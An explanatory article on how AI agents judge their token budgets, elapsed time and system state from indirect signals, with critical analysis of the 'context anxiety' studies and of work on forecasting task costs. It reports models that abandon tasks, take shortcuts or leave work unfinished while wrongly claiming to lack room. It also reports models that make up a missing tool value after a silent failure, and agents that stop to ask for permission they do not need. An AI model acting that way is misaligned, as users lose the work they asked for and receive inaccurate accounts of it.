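# How AI Agents Judge Their Own Resources and System State from Indirect Signals

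## What an agent can and cannot know about its own state

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps, choosing actions and receiving their results. Today a language model usually chooses the actions, and the task might be to repair a program, answer a customer or run a series of experiments. While it works, the agent acts on beliefs about itself and the system it runs in, such as how much money is left, how much time has passed, whether the last command worked and whether a server is healthy. It often infers these from signals that usually, but not always, match the actual state. Engineers met this problem long before language models. A spacecraft landing on a planet infers its altitude from its sensors, and the software that distributes traffic across a data centre infers from an automatic test whether a server can take more.

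### How the model and its harness exchange information

A language model reads and writes text, and the ordinary software around it, called the harness, does the rest. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) defines a harness by four components: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; a mechanism that determines what enters and leaves the model's input; and controls such as limits and verification.

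*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The harness assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, then sends it to a server. The server splits the text into tokens, the units a language model reads and writes, each roughly three-quarters of an English word. The model then generates new tokens, which form either a final answer or a tool call, a written request for an action such as running the command that lists the files in a folder. The harness, not the model, runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat for hundreds of rounds, until the model writes a message to the user without requesting another tool.

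Codex keeps every request stateless, meaning the server holds no memory of the previous request, so the harness sends the whole history again each time. At step 50, the model therefore has only its training and the contents of that step's request to go on. The request's length is limited by the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once, including its own output. When the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter substitute, which may omit details the model read earlier.

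### What reaches the model

A model knows its token use, the time, its spending and the state of its files only if something writes them into its context or it checks. Codex writes some of this in. A short message near the start of the prompt gives the current working folder and the user's command shell, and if the folder changes midway, the harness appends a new message. The sample that Bolin prints contains no clock or token count.

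Xu, Li and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers*, tested how well models can estimate the size of a transcript without a count. They took transcripts from 29 agent runs, cut each one at the point where the agent had first chosen to move material out of its context, and removed every figure that might reveal the size. They then asked four models how many tokens each transcript contained. The median error ranged from 43% for the best model to 84% for the worst. When they added a ledger of sizes at the top, the error fell to zero for all four. This second result is close to trivial, since the models only had to copy or add up the numbers, but it shows that the earlier errors came from missing information rather than an inability to use it.

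*Context Language Models* (2026) reports that models asked to estimate the length of long inputs kept returning the same stock values, such as 6,200, 9,800 or 10,400 tokens. The paper conjectures that the models picked up these values from token counts in their training data. Inserting a true count partway through the input improved the estimates, and it helped more the closer it was to the point where the model had to answer.

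Some providers tell the model how many tokens it has left. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, as it stood in June 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 receive their token total at the start of a conversation and an update after each tool call, for example that they have used 35,000 of 1,000,000 tokens and have 965,000 left. In other set-ups the agent has to look this up. Each agent in *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) had ten hours and five million tokens for its run and could use a tool to check how much of either remained.

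An agent usually has to look up the time. A language model "has no internal clock" (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, *AgentTime*, 2026) and can only infer the time from its context, but the common coding agents can call a tool that reads the clock. An agent that has such a tool may still not use it. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) treats it as an open question whether an agent will look up the date when a user returns after a break without mentioning the break.

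An agent's context may not include how much money it has spent or has left. In a spending controller that OpenAI describes for developers, the application tracks spending outside the model, so the model does not need to see the balance. Before each request, the application sets aside the most that the reply could cost, and afterwards it returns what the reply did not use. In one example, a support ticket has a budget of 2 cents. The first reply costs 1 cent. The next could cost up to 1.46 cents, which is more than the 1 cent left, so the application stops.

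An agent's knowledge of files comes from the output of earlier commands. If the agent reads a file at step 10 and the user edits it at step 30, the old text stays in the transcript, and nothing marks it as out of date unless the harness adds a notice.

### Proxy indicators and direct checks

A proxy indicator is a signal that usually goes along with the quantity the agent cares about but does not measure it. The number of steps taken is a proxy for tokens spent, and a message reading "done" is a proxy for a file having arrived. A direct check measures the quantity a decision depends on at the moment the agent makes that decision. For instance, before deleting an original file, an agent can open the copy and compare the two.

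The difference between them is one of degree, because a counter is also a signal, and its accuracy depends on how the software produces it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that the common rule of four characters to a token can be off by 20–40% for program code, structured data or text in languages other than English. A harness that counts by this rule gives the agent an estimate that looks like a measurement. Counters can also lose track of earlier use. Docker's agent runtime keeps its budget counters in memory, so restarting the server resets them to zero even when an old conversation resumes with its history intact. The countdown described in Anthropic's *Task budgets* has a similar weakness. If the developer's own code shortens the message history, the server has no record of how much of the budget the agent used on the removed part, and the countdown restarts from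 the full total unless the code supplies the figure.

Since no reading is beyond doubt, it helps to put three questions to any proposed check.

- Does it measure the right quantity? A file listing can show that a backup exists. It cannot show that the backup is complete or that anyone could restore from it.
- Is it current? A listing from twenty steps ago describes the folder of twenty steps ago.
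- Could the fault that misled the agent mislead the check too? Imagine an agent that believes it is connected to a test database when it is in fact connected to the live one. It asks, over the same connection, whether the table it means to delete is there. The table is there, and the check passes, because the question went down the very connection that was wrong. Asking the server for its name would have been a better check, provided that the agent knew what name to expect.

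*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a software verifier that checks the resulting state after each action, without changing it, and returns true, false or unknown. The verifier can return "unknown" because many systems take a moment to show an update, and a check made too early would otherwise report that a successful action had failed. According to the paper, verifiers can also be wrong. An incomplete one may accept a half-finished action as finished, and one that is too strict may cause the agent to repeat something it has already done. Checks also use tokens and take time, so an agent cannot run one before every step.

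### Four ways a proxy misleads

Much of what an agent reads back from its tools shows that a command was received, not that it took effect. Similarly, the light on a lift's call button shows that the press registered, even if the lift is stuck between floors. Language models rely heavily on this kind of signal. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) planted faults in the tools of six models over 1,920 trials. When the tool reported an error, the agents treated it as a problem in 91.3% of trials. When the tool returned a wrong value in the proper format, they did so in 58.8%. The second figure probably overstates how well they detected these faults, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials that had none. Prompting the agents to check after every call did not close the gap between the two kinds of fault.

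*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that the model under an ordinary deployment prompt never made up the missing value when a tool reported a server error or a timeout. When the tool reported success but left out the value, the model stated one anyway in up to 45.3% of cases.

**A reading that was accurate when taken can become stale.** How quickly this happens depends on the information. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) contrasts a stock price, which may need fetching again within seconds or minutes, with a list of United Nations members, which might be usable for a year. An agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen can fall out of date while it is thinking. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) defines a stale action as one that was valid on the screen the agent saw but is no longer valid on the screen where it is carried out. This can happen when a dialogue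 box pops up while the model is still composing its click.

**A reading may cover a different scope than the agent assumes.** OpenAI's controller counts the cost of model tokens but leaves out hosted tools and other charges, so a run can cost more than its budget even when the controller shows it within budget. Docker's time limit counts only the time that agents spend working, so an agent that treats it as wall-clock time will misjudge when it ends. "Tokens used" can also be a weighted total. *Agent in a Bottle* counts an output token at twice the rate of a fresh input token, and a cached input token at a tenth of the fresh input rate.

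Anthropic's documentation of its task budgets works through a case in which two correct counts disagree. An agent with a budget of 100,000 tokens makes three requests:

| Request | Tokens sent | Tokens counted against the budget | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 20 | 5,000 | about 95,000 |
| 2 | about 7,800 | 6,800 | about 88,200 |
| 3 | about 13,000 | 7,200 | about 81,000 |
| Total | about 20,820 | 19,000 | |

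The application resends the whole history with every request, while the budget counts each piece once, when the model first generates or sees it. The two totals are still close after three requests, but they then diverge because the total sent grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. An agent that mistook the total sent for the amount counted against its budget would think it had far less left than it did.

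An agent's own impression of effort is an unreliable guide to the resources it has used. This impression is an estimate that a language model produces from the general look of its transcript, such as many steps, long outputs and several failed attempts; the word implies nothing about feelings. Xu and colleagues measured errors of 43–84% in estimates of this kind. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) found that models asked beforehand how long an agentic task would take them overestimated by a factor of five to ten, and that their estimates after finishing were even less accurate. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that retrospective estimates got much worse when they removed the time cues from the transcript, which suggests that the better estimates came from reading those cues rather than from any sense of duration.

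### Remaining allowance and remaining cost

Even an agent with a perfect token counter can confuse how many tokens it has left with how many its task still needs. Suppose it has used 120,000 tokens of a 200,000-token limit. The counter will show 80,000 remaining whether the task needs another 50,000, which would leave 30,000 unused, or another 150,000, which would leave the agent 70,000 short.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, a study of whether agents can predict their own costs, give the distinction a notation. Let $B$ be the limit, $C_k$ the amount spent after step $k$, and $C_T$ the total when the task ends at step $T$. The remaining allowance is $B - C_k$, and both terms are on record at step $k$. The remaining cost is

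$$R_k = C_T - C_k,$$

and $C_T$ does not exist yet. The agent can finish within its limit if $R_k \le B - C_k$, so the decision it faces compares a number it can look up with a number it can only forecast. To obtain true values of $R_k$ for their experiments, Lin and colleagues had to let agents run each task to its end without any limit, and only afterwards go back and ask for a forecast at each earlier step.

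Sources use "remaining" for different quantities. Lin and colleagues use "remaining budget" for $R_k$, the remaining cost, while the "remaining" setting in Anthropic's task budgets holds the allowance that is left. A reader who misses the difference will mistake a forecast for a balance, or the reverse.

The same split between allowance and cost applies outside the model's own computation. Lin and colleagues separate internal budgets, chiefly tokens, from external ones, which the agent's actions use up in the world. In their simulated warehouse, the external budgets are dollars, weeks and storage space. A bank balance shows the agent its allowance, but checking it more often does not reveal the cost, which is what the business will have to pay before its next income arrives.

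An agent can estimate its remaining token use by extrapolating. If it has used 120,000 tokens on 12 steps of a 20-step plan, it has averaged 10,000 a step, and the remaining 8 steps should use 80,000, exactly what it has left. But the agent guessed the number of steps at the outset, and one failing test at step 15 could add six more. The models that Lin and colleagues tested also underestimated remaining token use more often than they overestimated it.

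## Believing the context window is nearly full

An agent can misjudge how many tokens it has left, as well as how many the rest of its task will need. It may believe its context window is nearly full when most of it is free, and so rush, skip steps or give up. Engineers call this "context anxiety", an informal name that implies nothing about feelings.

### Devin and Claude Sonnet 4.5

In September 2025, Cognition moved Devin, its software engineering agent whose sessions can last for hours, to Anthropic's new Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had to redesign parts of the agent around the model's habits. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes it as the first model the company had seen that was aware of its own context window. As a session neared the limit, the model summarised its progress and settled on fixes more quickly. This would be sensible with little room left, but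 the model also took shortcuts and left tasks unfinished when it had plenty.

As the window filled, the model also wrote more notes to itself in files, and in some sessions it used more tokens on summaries than on the problem. It ran many tool calls at once early in a session and became more cautious later. Parallel calls fill the window faster, so running them early brought on the hurried phase sooner.

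The model's estimates of its remaining tokens were consistently too low, but very precise. Suppose an agent reports that it has 23,400 tokens left when it has 90,000. Because the figure is so exact, a developer could mistake the guess for a reading from a counter.

Cognition tried to correct the behaviour with a firm reminder at the start of the prompt. This was not enough, so the engineers repeated it at the end. The post doesn't explain why one reminder failed. Distance may have mattered, since an instruction at the start is tens of thousands of tokens back by the time the window fills.

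Another repair changed the apparent limit instead of the instructions. Anthropic offered a test version of Sonnet 4.5 with a window of 1 million tokens. Cognition switched it on but capped Devin's use at 200,000 tokens, the size of the ordinary window. Devin could use no more tokens than before, but it stopped taking shortcuts. With 150,000 tokens used, the larger window has 850,000 left, compared with 50,000 in an ordinary one.

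This repair is the post's best evidence that a belief about space was driving the behaviour, because only the nominal limit changed while the model and the usable space stayed the same. It is still an engineering team's observation, not an experiment, and Cognition does not report how often the model stopped early before or after the change. Cognition does report a 12% improvement for the new Devin on the company's own test of junior developers' tasks, but that figure measures the effect of the whole rebuild, not of this repair alone.

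### The token counter

Sonnet 4.5 is one of the Claude models that receive their total token budget and a running count of the tokens left, at least when a developer uses it through Anthropic's own interface. Anthropic inserts these figures automatically, so the developer does not turn on the counter or send the figures.

*Understanding the context window*, Anthropic's documentation from about the time of Cognition's post, gives the total as 200,000 tokens as standard, 500,000 for enterprise users of the Claude app and 1 million for developers with the larger test window. Anthropic wrote that it had trained the model to use the count to keep working until the end, and compared a model without a count to a contestant in a cooking show who has no clock. Anthropic's *Key improvements over Sonnet 4* credits the counter with helping to prevent "premature task abandonment", the fault Cognition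 reported.

Cognition does not say in its post whether the counter was on in Devin, and the evidence conflicts. The success of the larger window suggests that it was. Developers requested that window through a setting in the request, outside the text the model reads. Unless the setting also changed something else about how Anthropic ran the model, the model could react to it only if something wrote the new total into its context, as the counter does.

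The low estimates of remaining tokens suggest that the model had no running count in its context. With a count, it would only have had to copy the number, and Xu and colleagues found that models make no errors when the sizes are in front of them. An out-of-date count would normally be too high, because a session uses up tokens between updates. It could be too low only if Devin had shortened its history in the meantime, which Devin's harness does in long sessions. Cognition does not report what the model was reading when it produced its figures.

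Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about which models receive the counter. The June 2026 version of one page listed Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. A newer copy says that only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 receive it, while Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* still includes Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5. A developer who needs to know would do better to ask the model in a test run whether its context contains a counter, and to compare the answer with the usage figures returned with every reply.

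### Compaction and context resets

Anthropic's engineers saw the same behaviour in a harness that builds whole applications without supervision. Such a job outgrows the context window, and there are two common ways to continue it. In compaction, the harness replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a summary, and the same agent continues from the shortened history. In a context reset, the harness clears the window and starts a new agent from a handoff note that gives the state of the work and the next steps.

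Anthropic found that compaction alone was not enough for Sonnet 4.5 to perform well on long tasks, and resets became essential. According to Anthropic, compaction continues the same session rather than giving the agent a fresh start, so the tendency to wrap up can persist after the context is summarized.

Resets make the harness more complicated, use extra tokens and add delay. They also depend on the handoff note. Cognition tried having Devin rely on the notes that Sonnet 4.5 wrote for itself instead of Cognition's own memory system, and performance fell. The notes sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details, and the model could not identify what was missing.

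A simpler fix is to explain the harness to the model. In its 2025 prompting guide for the Claude 4 models, Anthropic warned that Claude may try to wrap up as it nears the context limit. The guide includes a paragraph that developers can add to tell the model that the harness will compact the window automatically, so it can save its progress and continue. That paragraph is true as long as the harness does compact the window, whereas Cognition's trick depends on the model believing that its limit is five times the real one.

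The same paragraph ends with an instruction never to stop early, regardless of how much context remains. If the harness doesn't compact the context, an agent that obeys will reach the context limit with its work unsaved. Another sample prompt in the guide addresses this risk by instructing the model not to run out of context with significant uncommitted work.

When the engineers moved their harness to Claude Opus 4.5, the early stopping largely went away. They dropped the resets and ran each agent as one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* makes the stronger claim that the behaviour "was gone" and the resets had become "dead weight". With Opus 4.6, the engineers also stopped dividing the work into short stages, and the agent that wrote the code ran coherently for more than two hours.

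Neither account gives counts, and two other changes could have contributed. Models also tend to lose coherence on long tasks as the context window fills, and resets help with that too. If Opus 4.5 stays coherent longer, resets would have become less useful even if its beliefs about the remaining space were no more accurate.

The token counter is the other possible cause. If Anthropic's current documentation also describes the setup at that time, Opus 4.5 never received one. Switching from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 would then have both changed the model and removed the counter, and either change could have caused the improvement. Running Opus 4.5 with a counter, or Sonnet 4.5 without one, would separate the two effects, but neither post reports such a run.

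### The Tower of Hanoi experiment

Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML, tried to measure context anxiety under controlled conditions. They used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution with $n$ disks takes

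$$2^n - 1$$

moves, so 3 disks need 7 moves and 12 disks need 4,095. This lets the experimenters know in advance how long a complete answer must be. The prompt asked each model to reason first and then to write out every move on its own line.

They gave the puzzle to six models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5, OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking. Each model received 270 problems. Of the 1,620 runs, 35 were lost to technical errors, leaving 1,585 usable.

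The main text describes 30 problems for each size from 2 to 12 disks, which would make 330. The total is lower because the team skipped 9 and 11 disks to save resources, according to an appendix. The appendix's table of accuracies is harder to reconcile with 30 problems per size. A model that misses one problem in 30 scores 0.97, yet the table contains scores of 0.98 and 0.99, which would take more problems.

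The 30 problems are also probably all versions of a single puzzle. The team used five sets of peg labels, and there are six ways to choose a starting peg and a target peg, which gives exactly 30 combinations.

#### Finding the worry in the text

To detect context anxiety, the team had other language models read each model's written reasoning and count statements that the final answer would be too long, impractical or impossible to write out, such as "I cannot print all the moves". A failed attempt counted as anxiety-driven if the model abandoned the task while claiming it lacked the resources, and as capability-driven if it tried and got the moves wrong.

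The judges were fairly noisy. When the team ran six of them on the same material, pairs of judges agreed 77.9% of the time. Three people also labelled 50 of the transcripts. Compared with their consensus, the judges reported anxiety in 21.2% of the transcripts without it and missed it in 20.0% of those with it. The three people did not agree especially well either, scoring 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

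The share of failures that counted as anxiety-driven varied widely between models. The table shows it beside each model's output cap (the most tokens the model could write in a reply) and the length of a full answer at 12 disks. The answer lengths are based on the paper's figures of about 25 tokens a move for the Claude models and 13 for the others.

| Model | Output cap (tokens) | Full answer at 12 disks (tokens) | Failures classed as anxiety-driven |
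|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 64,000 | about 102,000 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 60,000 | about 53,000 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 60,000 | about 53,000 | 41.6% |
| o4-mini | 128,000 | about 53,000 | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64,000 | about 102,000 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65,536 | about 53,000 | 5.1% |

Igbinedion and colleagues state that they chose the hardest puzzles so that a complete answer would still fit. By their own figures, this is not true for the two Claude models, because a 12-disk answer takes about 102,000 tokens and their cap was 64,000. Sonnet 3.7 declined almost all of the hardest problems, and at 12 disks it was apparently right to. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 had room for the list of moves with fewer than 7,000 tokens left over, and their reasoning would also have had to fit in that space if it counted towards the cap. The figure of 25 tokens a move may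 be too high, because the table of accuracies shows Sonnet 4.5 solving 2% of the 12-disk puzzles, which should have been impossible.

At 10 disks, a full answer takes about 26,000 tokens on the Claude models and 13,000 on the others, so a model that gave up for lack of space was clearly mistaken.

#### The cost of the worry

Harder puzzles produce both more failures and more remarks about length, and some models are better than others. To allow for this, the team fitted a fixed-effects regression, which in effect compares answers from the same model and at the same number of disks:

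$$Y_{idm} = \alpha + \beta_1 C_{idm} + \mu_m + \gamma_d + \varepsilon_{idm}$$

Here $Y_{idm}$ records whether model $m$ solved problem $i$ with $d$ disks, and $C_{idm}$ records whether the judges found anxiety in its reasoning. The term $\mu_m$ accounts for the model's general ability, $\gamma_d$ accounts for the puzzle's difficulty, and $\varepsilon_{idm}$ is the error term. The estimate of $\beta_1$ was −0.153, meaning that accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower when the judges found anxiety, after adjusting for model ability and puzzle difficulty.

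The team ran the same regression on the length of the 1,007 correct answers for which it had data. Answers with anxiety were 2,323 tokens longer, which the paper reports as 54%. That percentage treats the intercept $\alpha$ as the average length of an answer without anxiety, but in a regression of this kind the intercept's meaning depends on which model and size serve as the baseline, so the token figure is safer.

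The 15.3-point gap partly counts the same event twice. Only a complete list of moves counted as correct, so when a model writes "I won't be able to output all the steps" and stops short, the judges record anxiety and the grader records a failure. The regression also assumes that an extra disk makes the puzzle harder by the same amount for every model, but at 8 disks o4-mini solved 61% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 22%. Noise in the judges' ratings probably has the opposite effect, since random errors would make the true gap look smaller than it is.

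The extra length of correct answers has a simpler explanation than anxiety. Two correct solutions to the same puzzle normally contain the same moves, so most of the additional 2,323 tokens must be reasoning. When a model reasons for longer, it has more chances to mention length, and a judge has more text where it might find such a mention.

A second task gives a reason to doubt the effect on length. The team had the models find shortest paths through grids with blocked squares, and accuracy was again lower when the judges found anxiety. But correct answers with anxiety were shorter than those without it, whereas in the Tower of Hanoi they were longer. The paper still presents the two tasks as agreeing.

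### Does a bad estimate make a model give up?

Igbinedion and colleagues propose that models give up because they overestimate how many tokens a solution needs. To test this they divided each model's estimate by the true count:

$$T = \frac{\text{estimated tokens}}{\text{actual tokens}}$$

A value of 1 is a perfect estimate. The most extreme 1% of values at each end were replaced with the nearest remaining value to limit the influence of outliers. On average, the estimates were about 24% too high with anxiety and 19% too low without it.

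The difference is statistically clear, but it does not show that the estimates caused anything. After the model had finished, the team showed it its own solution and asked how many tokens the final answer contained, excluding the reasoning. The model was therefore estimating the length of an existing text. The hypothesis concerns forecasts made before or during the work, which the team did not collect.

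A model that stops early also raises the ratio of guessed to actual tokens, because it has written fewer tokens. A puzzle with 8 disks takes 255 moves, or about 3,300 tokens at 13 tokens a move. Suppose a model always guesses that it has used 2,000 tokens. If it writes out the full solution, its guess is 40% too low. If it writes only 100 moves and a note that the pattern continues, it has used about 1,300 tokens, and its guess is 54% too high. The guess is the same in both cases, so it cannot be what made the model stop.

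*Context Language Models* found that real models kept returning a few stock values when asked for the length of an input. Guesses that vary less than the actual lengths will be too high for short answers and too low for long ones, which is the pattern in the Tower of Hanoi data.

In the paper, wrong answers with anxiety used more tokens than wrong answers without it, which counts against this explanation because the anxious failures were not generally short. However, the token counts may include the model's reasoning, while the estimate concerned only the final answer. A model could reason at length about whether the list will fit and then write very little of it. The paper does not report the length of the final answers separately.

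The longer failures also fit poorly with the paper's explanation that a model overestimates the task and stops before making any genuine attempt. A model convinced from the start that it had no room should stop quickly, after little work.

A better test would change the model's estimate. In a random half of the runs, the experimenters could tell the model how many tokens a full answer needs and how many it may write. If models gave up less often in those runs on puzzles whose full answers fit within the limit, a wrong estimate would be part of the cause. Without such a test, overestimating is only known to correlate with giving up, and that correlation has at least one ordinary explanation.

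### Training the behaviour away

The team also tested whether training could reduce the behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download and modify, by training it further on transcripts in which it or a stronger model had solved the puzzle and the judges had found no anxiety. They trained it only on the reasoning in those transcripts, not the lists of moves.

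For comparison, they trained a second copy on the same amount of data from correct transcripts, whether or not those contained anxiety. This control matters because training on correct solutions could improve a model regardless of what the transcripts contain about length.

The training puzzles had even numbers of disks and the test puzzles had odd numbers. The team also tried both copies on the grid task, for which neither had trained. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of problems solved out of 30:

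| Test | Before training | Trained on correct answers without anxiety | Trained on all correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, 3 disks | 29 | 29 | 28 |
| Hanoi, 5 disks | 23 | 25 | 14 |
| Hanoi, 7 disks | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Grid, 5×5 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Grid, 7×7 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Grid, 9×9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The training reduced the remarks about length. The judges found anxiety in 28% of the 5-disk transcripts before training and 12% after, and at 7 disks the rate fell from 63% to 34%. So developers can train away at least part of this behaviour without enlarging the model.

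The gains in accuracy are much smaller. After the filtered training, the model solved two more Tower of Hanoi problems at 5 disks and one more at 7. At 7 disks, the judges found anxiety roughly half as often, but the model still failed 28 of the 30 problems. Giving up therefore explains few of this model's failures on this puzzle.

The largest improvement, on the 5×5 grids, came mostly from training on correct answers of any kind. The filtered copy went from 1 solved problem to 9, and the control from 1 to 7. A difference of two problems in 30 could easily be chance. The starting score is odd, since a model that could list 31 correct moves for 5 disks found almost none of the ten-move paths. It may have failed for a reason other than the search, such as the layout of the answer.

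The strongest evidence for the filter comes from the 5-disk problems, where the filtered copy solved 25 and the control solved 14. That gap is unlikely to be chance if the problems count as independent trials. But the untrained model solved 23, so most of the gap comes from the unfiltered examples making the control worse. Those examples may have taught the model to express anxiety about length. They may also have done harm because they were longer. In the main experiment, correct solutions with anxiety contained more reasoning, so the filter may have removed the longest examples too. A control matched for length would separate the two explanations.

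The retrained model remarked on length less often, but the published results include none of its token estimates. They do not show whether its estimates became more accurate, so the training does not test the proposed cause either.

### Why Sonnet 4.5 hurried in Devin but seldom in the puzzle

Cognition rebuilt its agent because of Sonnet 4.5, yet the judges attributed only 10.7% of the model's Tower of Hanoi failures to anxiety. Based on the paper's accuracy table, the model failed about 75 problems, so that is roughly eight cases.

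Some of the difference comes from what the observers were looking for. The engineers at Cognition noticed unfinished tasks and shortcuts, whether or not the model had mentioned a lack of space. The judges noticed only worries the model put into words, and the authors warn that this can miss quieter forms of giving up. If Sonnet 4.5 cut corners silently, the engineers would see anxiety in Devin, while the judges would see only an inability to solve the puzzle.

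The situations also differed. In Devin, the model made a long series of tool calls. Each call lengthened the history and, if the counter was on, reduced the number of tokens it showed as remaining. In the puzzle, the model received one short prompt and wrote one reply. Its window was nearly empty at the start, and the counter would not have updated without tool calls. The relevant limit in the puzzle was the 64,000 tokens allowed for a single reply, rather than the 200,000 allowed for the whole conversation.

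At 12 disks, Sonnet 4.5 may even have made the opposite mistake and overestimated how much room it had. It failed nearly all 30 of those problems, but the judges found anxiety in only about eight failures across all problem sizes. So in more than 20 cases, it apparently started a list of moves too long to fit in its reply, based on the paper's figure of 25 tokens a move.

Igbinedion and colleagues credit Cognition with coining the term context anxiety and treat the behaviours seen in the puzzle and in Devin as the same, but they may be separate. In the puzzle, a model judges from the task alone that the answer will be too long, without any reading to go on. In Devin, the model's behaviour changed as a session went on, and changing the nominal size of the window was enough to stop this. Better forecasts might help with the behaviour in the puzzle. Lin and colleagues' finding that models usually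 underestimate how many tokens a task needs suggests that they do not generally overestimate. The behaviour in Devin seems to depend on what the model can read about its limit.

Evidence from a later model supports the connection with displayed token counts. *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's guide to one of its 2026 models, describes rare cases in very long sessions in which the model suggests starting a new session, offers to summarise and hand over, or trims its own work. The most common trigger is a harness that shows the model a countdown of its remaining tokens. Anthropic doesn't report how often this happens or compare sessions with and without a countdown. Still, in 2025 it had presented the counter as a protection against abandoning tasks, and it now advises developers to avoid showing such counts where they can. Whether they should follow that advice depends on what else the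 agent needs the number for.

Agents also stop early for other reasons. The same guide separately lists a habit of ending a turn by saying something like "I'll now run X" without running anything, or by asking for permission the model doesn't need. Replying "continue" fixes it. A developer who sees an agent stop halfway should therefore read its last messages before assuming the context window was the cause.

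For harnesses that must show a countdown of remaining tokens, Anthropic suggests adding a sentence that assures the model it has ample context left. Because the sentence is fixed text, it will eventually become false and contradict the accurate counter unless the harness removes it in time.

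## Forecasting how much a task will still cost

An agent with context anxiety underestimates how much context it has left, but even an agent that knows exactly how much it has used can be too optimistic and underestimate how much more a task will need. Lin and colleagues measured this error in their BAGEN study, using GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. They ran the models with reasoning switched off or set low, so the results may understate what the models can do.

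The study uses four environments, three with an internal budget of tokens and one with external budgets:

| Environment | Task | Budget | Limit stated to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Push two boxes onto their targets on an 8×8 grid | Tokens | 2,500 |
| Search-R1 | Answer a question that takes several searches | Tokens | 3,500 |
| SWE-bench | Fix a reported fault in real software | Tokens | A median for each group of runs |
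| Warehouse | Manage stock and cash for a simulated firm | Dollars, weeks and storage space | Varies from case to case |

The paper's "remaining budget" is the remaining cost $R_k$, not the allowance.

### Recording a run and replaying it

Lin and colleagues first let a model finish a task without a limit. Then, for every turn except the last, they showed the same model the history up to that point, the cost of each turn so far, and a limit. The model had to give lower and upper bounds on the remaining cost, or answer "impossible" if it expected not to succeed within the limit.

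Suppose a Sokoban run takes five turns, which use 300, 250, 400, 350 and 200 tokens. After the second turn, the prompt lists the 300 and 250 tokens already used. The correct forecast for the remaining turns is 950 tokens. The model doesn't have to estimate its past usage, so any error is in its forecast.

However, "impossible" can mean either that a run would exhaust its token budget or that it would end in a wrong answer. A model that answers a Search-R1 question incorrectly after 800 tokens, for example, fails with 2,700 tokens left. Opus needed fewer than two turns on average on Search-R1, so many of its failures there were probably wrong answers. A model that called such a run feasible was wrong about its answer but may have been right about how many tokens it needed.

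Replay also differs from live work. The recorded model had no limit to stay within, and Cognition's experience with Devin suggests that a model's belief about its limit can change how it works. The forecast came in a separate request, so it could not affect the run. Lin and colleagues chose this design because forecasting itself uses tokens, and they left forecasting during live work to future research.

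### Scoring an interval

For runs that succeeded, Lin and colleagues scored an interval from $L$ to $H$ as

$$S_k = \mathbf{1}[L \le R_k \le H] \cdot \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{H-L}{R_k}\right).$$

The first factor is 1 if the interval contains the true number of remaining tokens and 0 if it doesn't. The second is higher for narrower intervals. If the true number is 1,000, an interval of 800 to 1,200 contains it and is 400 wide, so it scores 0.6. An interval of 500 to 900 has the same width but doesn't contain 1,000, so it scores 0.

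This formula can give a low score to an interval that accurately reflects the agent's uncertainty. Suppose an agent is about to run its tests and will need 500 more tokens if they pass and 2,000 if they fail. An interval of 500 to 2,000 covers both cases but scores 0 if the tests pass and 0.25 if they fail. A narrow interval around 500 would score close to 1 whenever the tests passed. The prompts also don't set a confidence level, such as 90%, so the agent has no target for how often its intervals should contain the true value.

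The "reward" column in the paper's results table cannot be this score alone, because the average score can't exceed the hit rate, which is the share of intervals that contain the true cost. For Gemini on Sokoban, the reward is 0.313 and the hit rate is 8.8%, or 0.088. The hit rates are easier to interpret.

### Forecasts that are too low

Lin and colleagues report that the bias towards low forecasts held for all 20 combinations of model and environment, and at every stage of a run, although a caption in the appendix limits this to "most" models. Overestimates became more common late in a run but remained the minority. Hit rates ranged from zero (Qwen on Search-R1) to 50.2% (Gemini on Warehouse), and no other combination reached half.

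*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found the same bias in forecasts made before the work began. The researchers gave eight models 500 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. Each model could look through the code and run commands, but had to estimate how many tokens it would use to fix the problem instead of fixing it. All eight underestimated their token use. The highest correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens.

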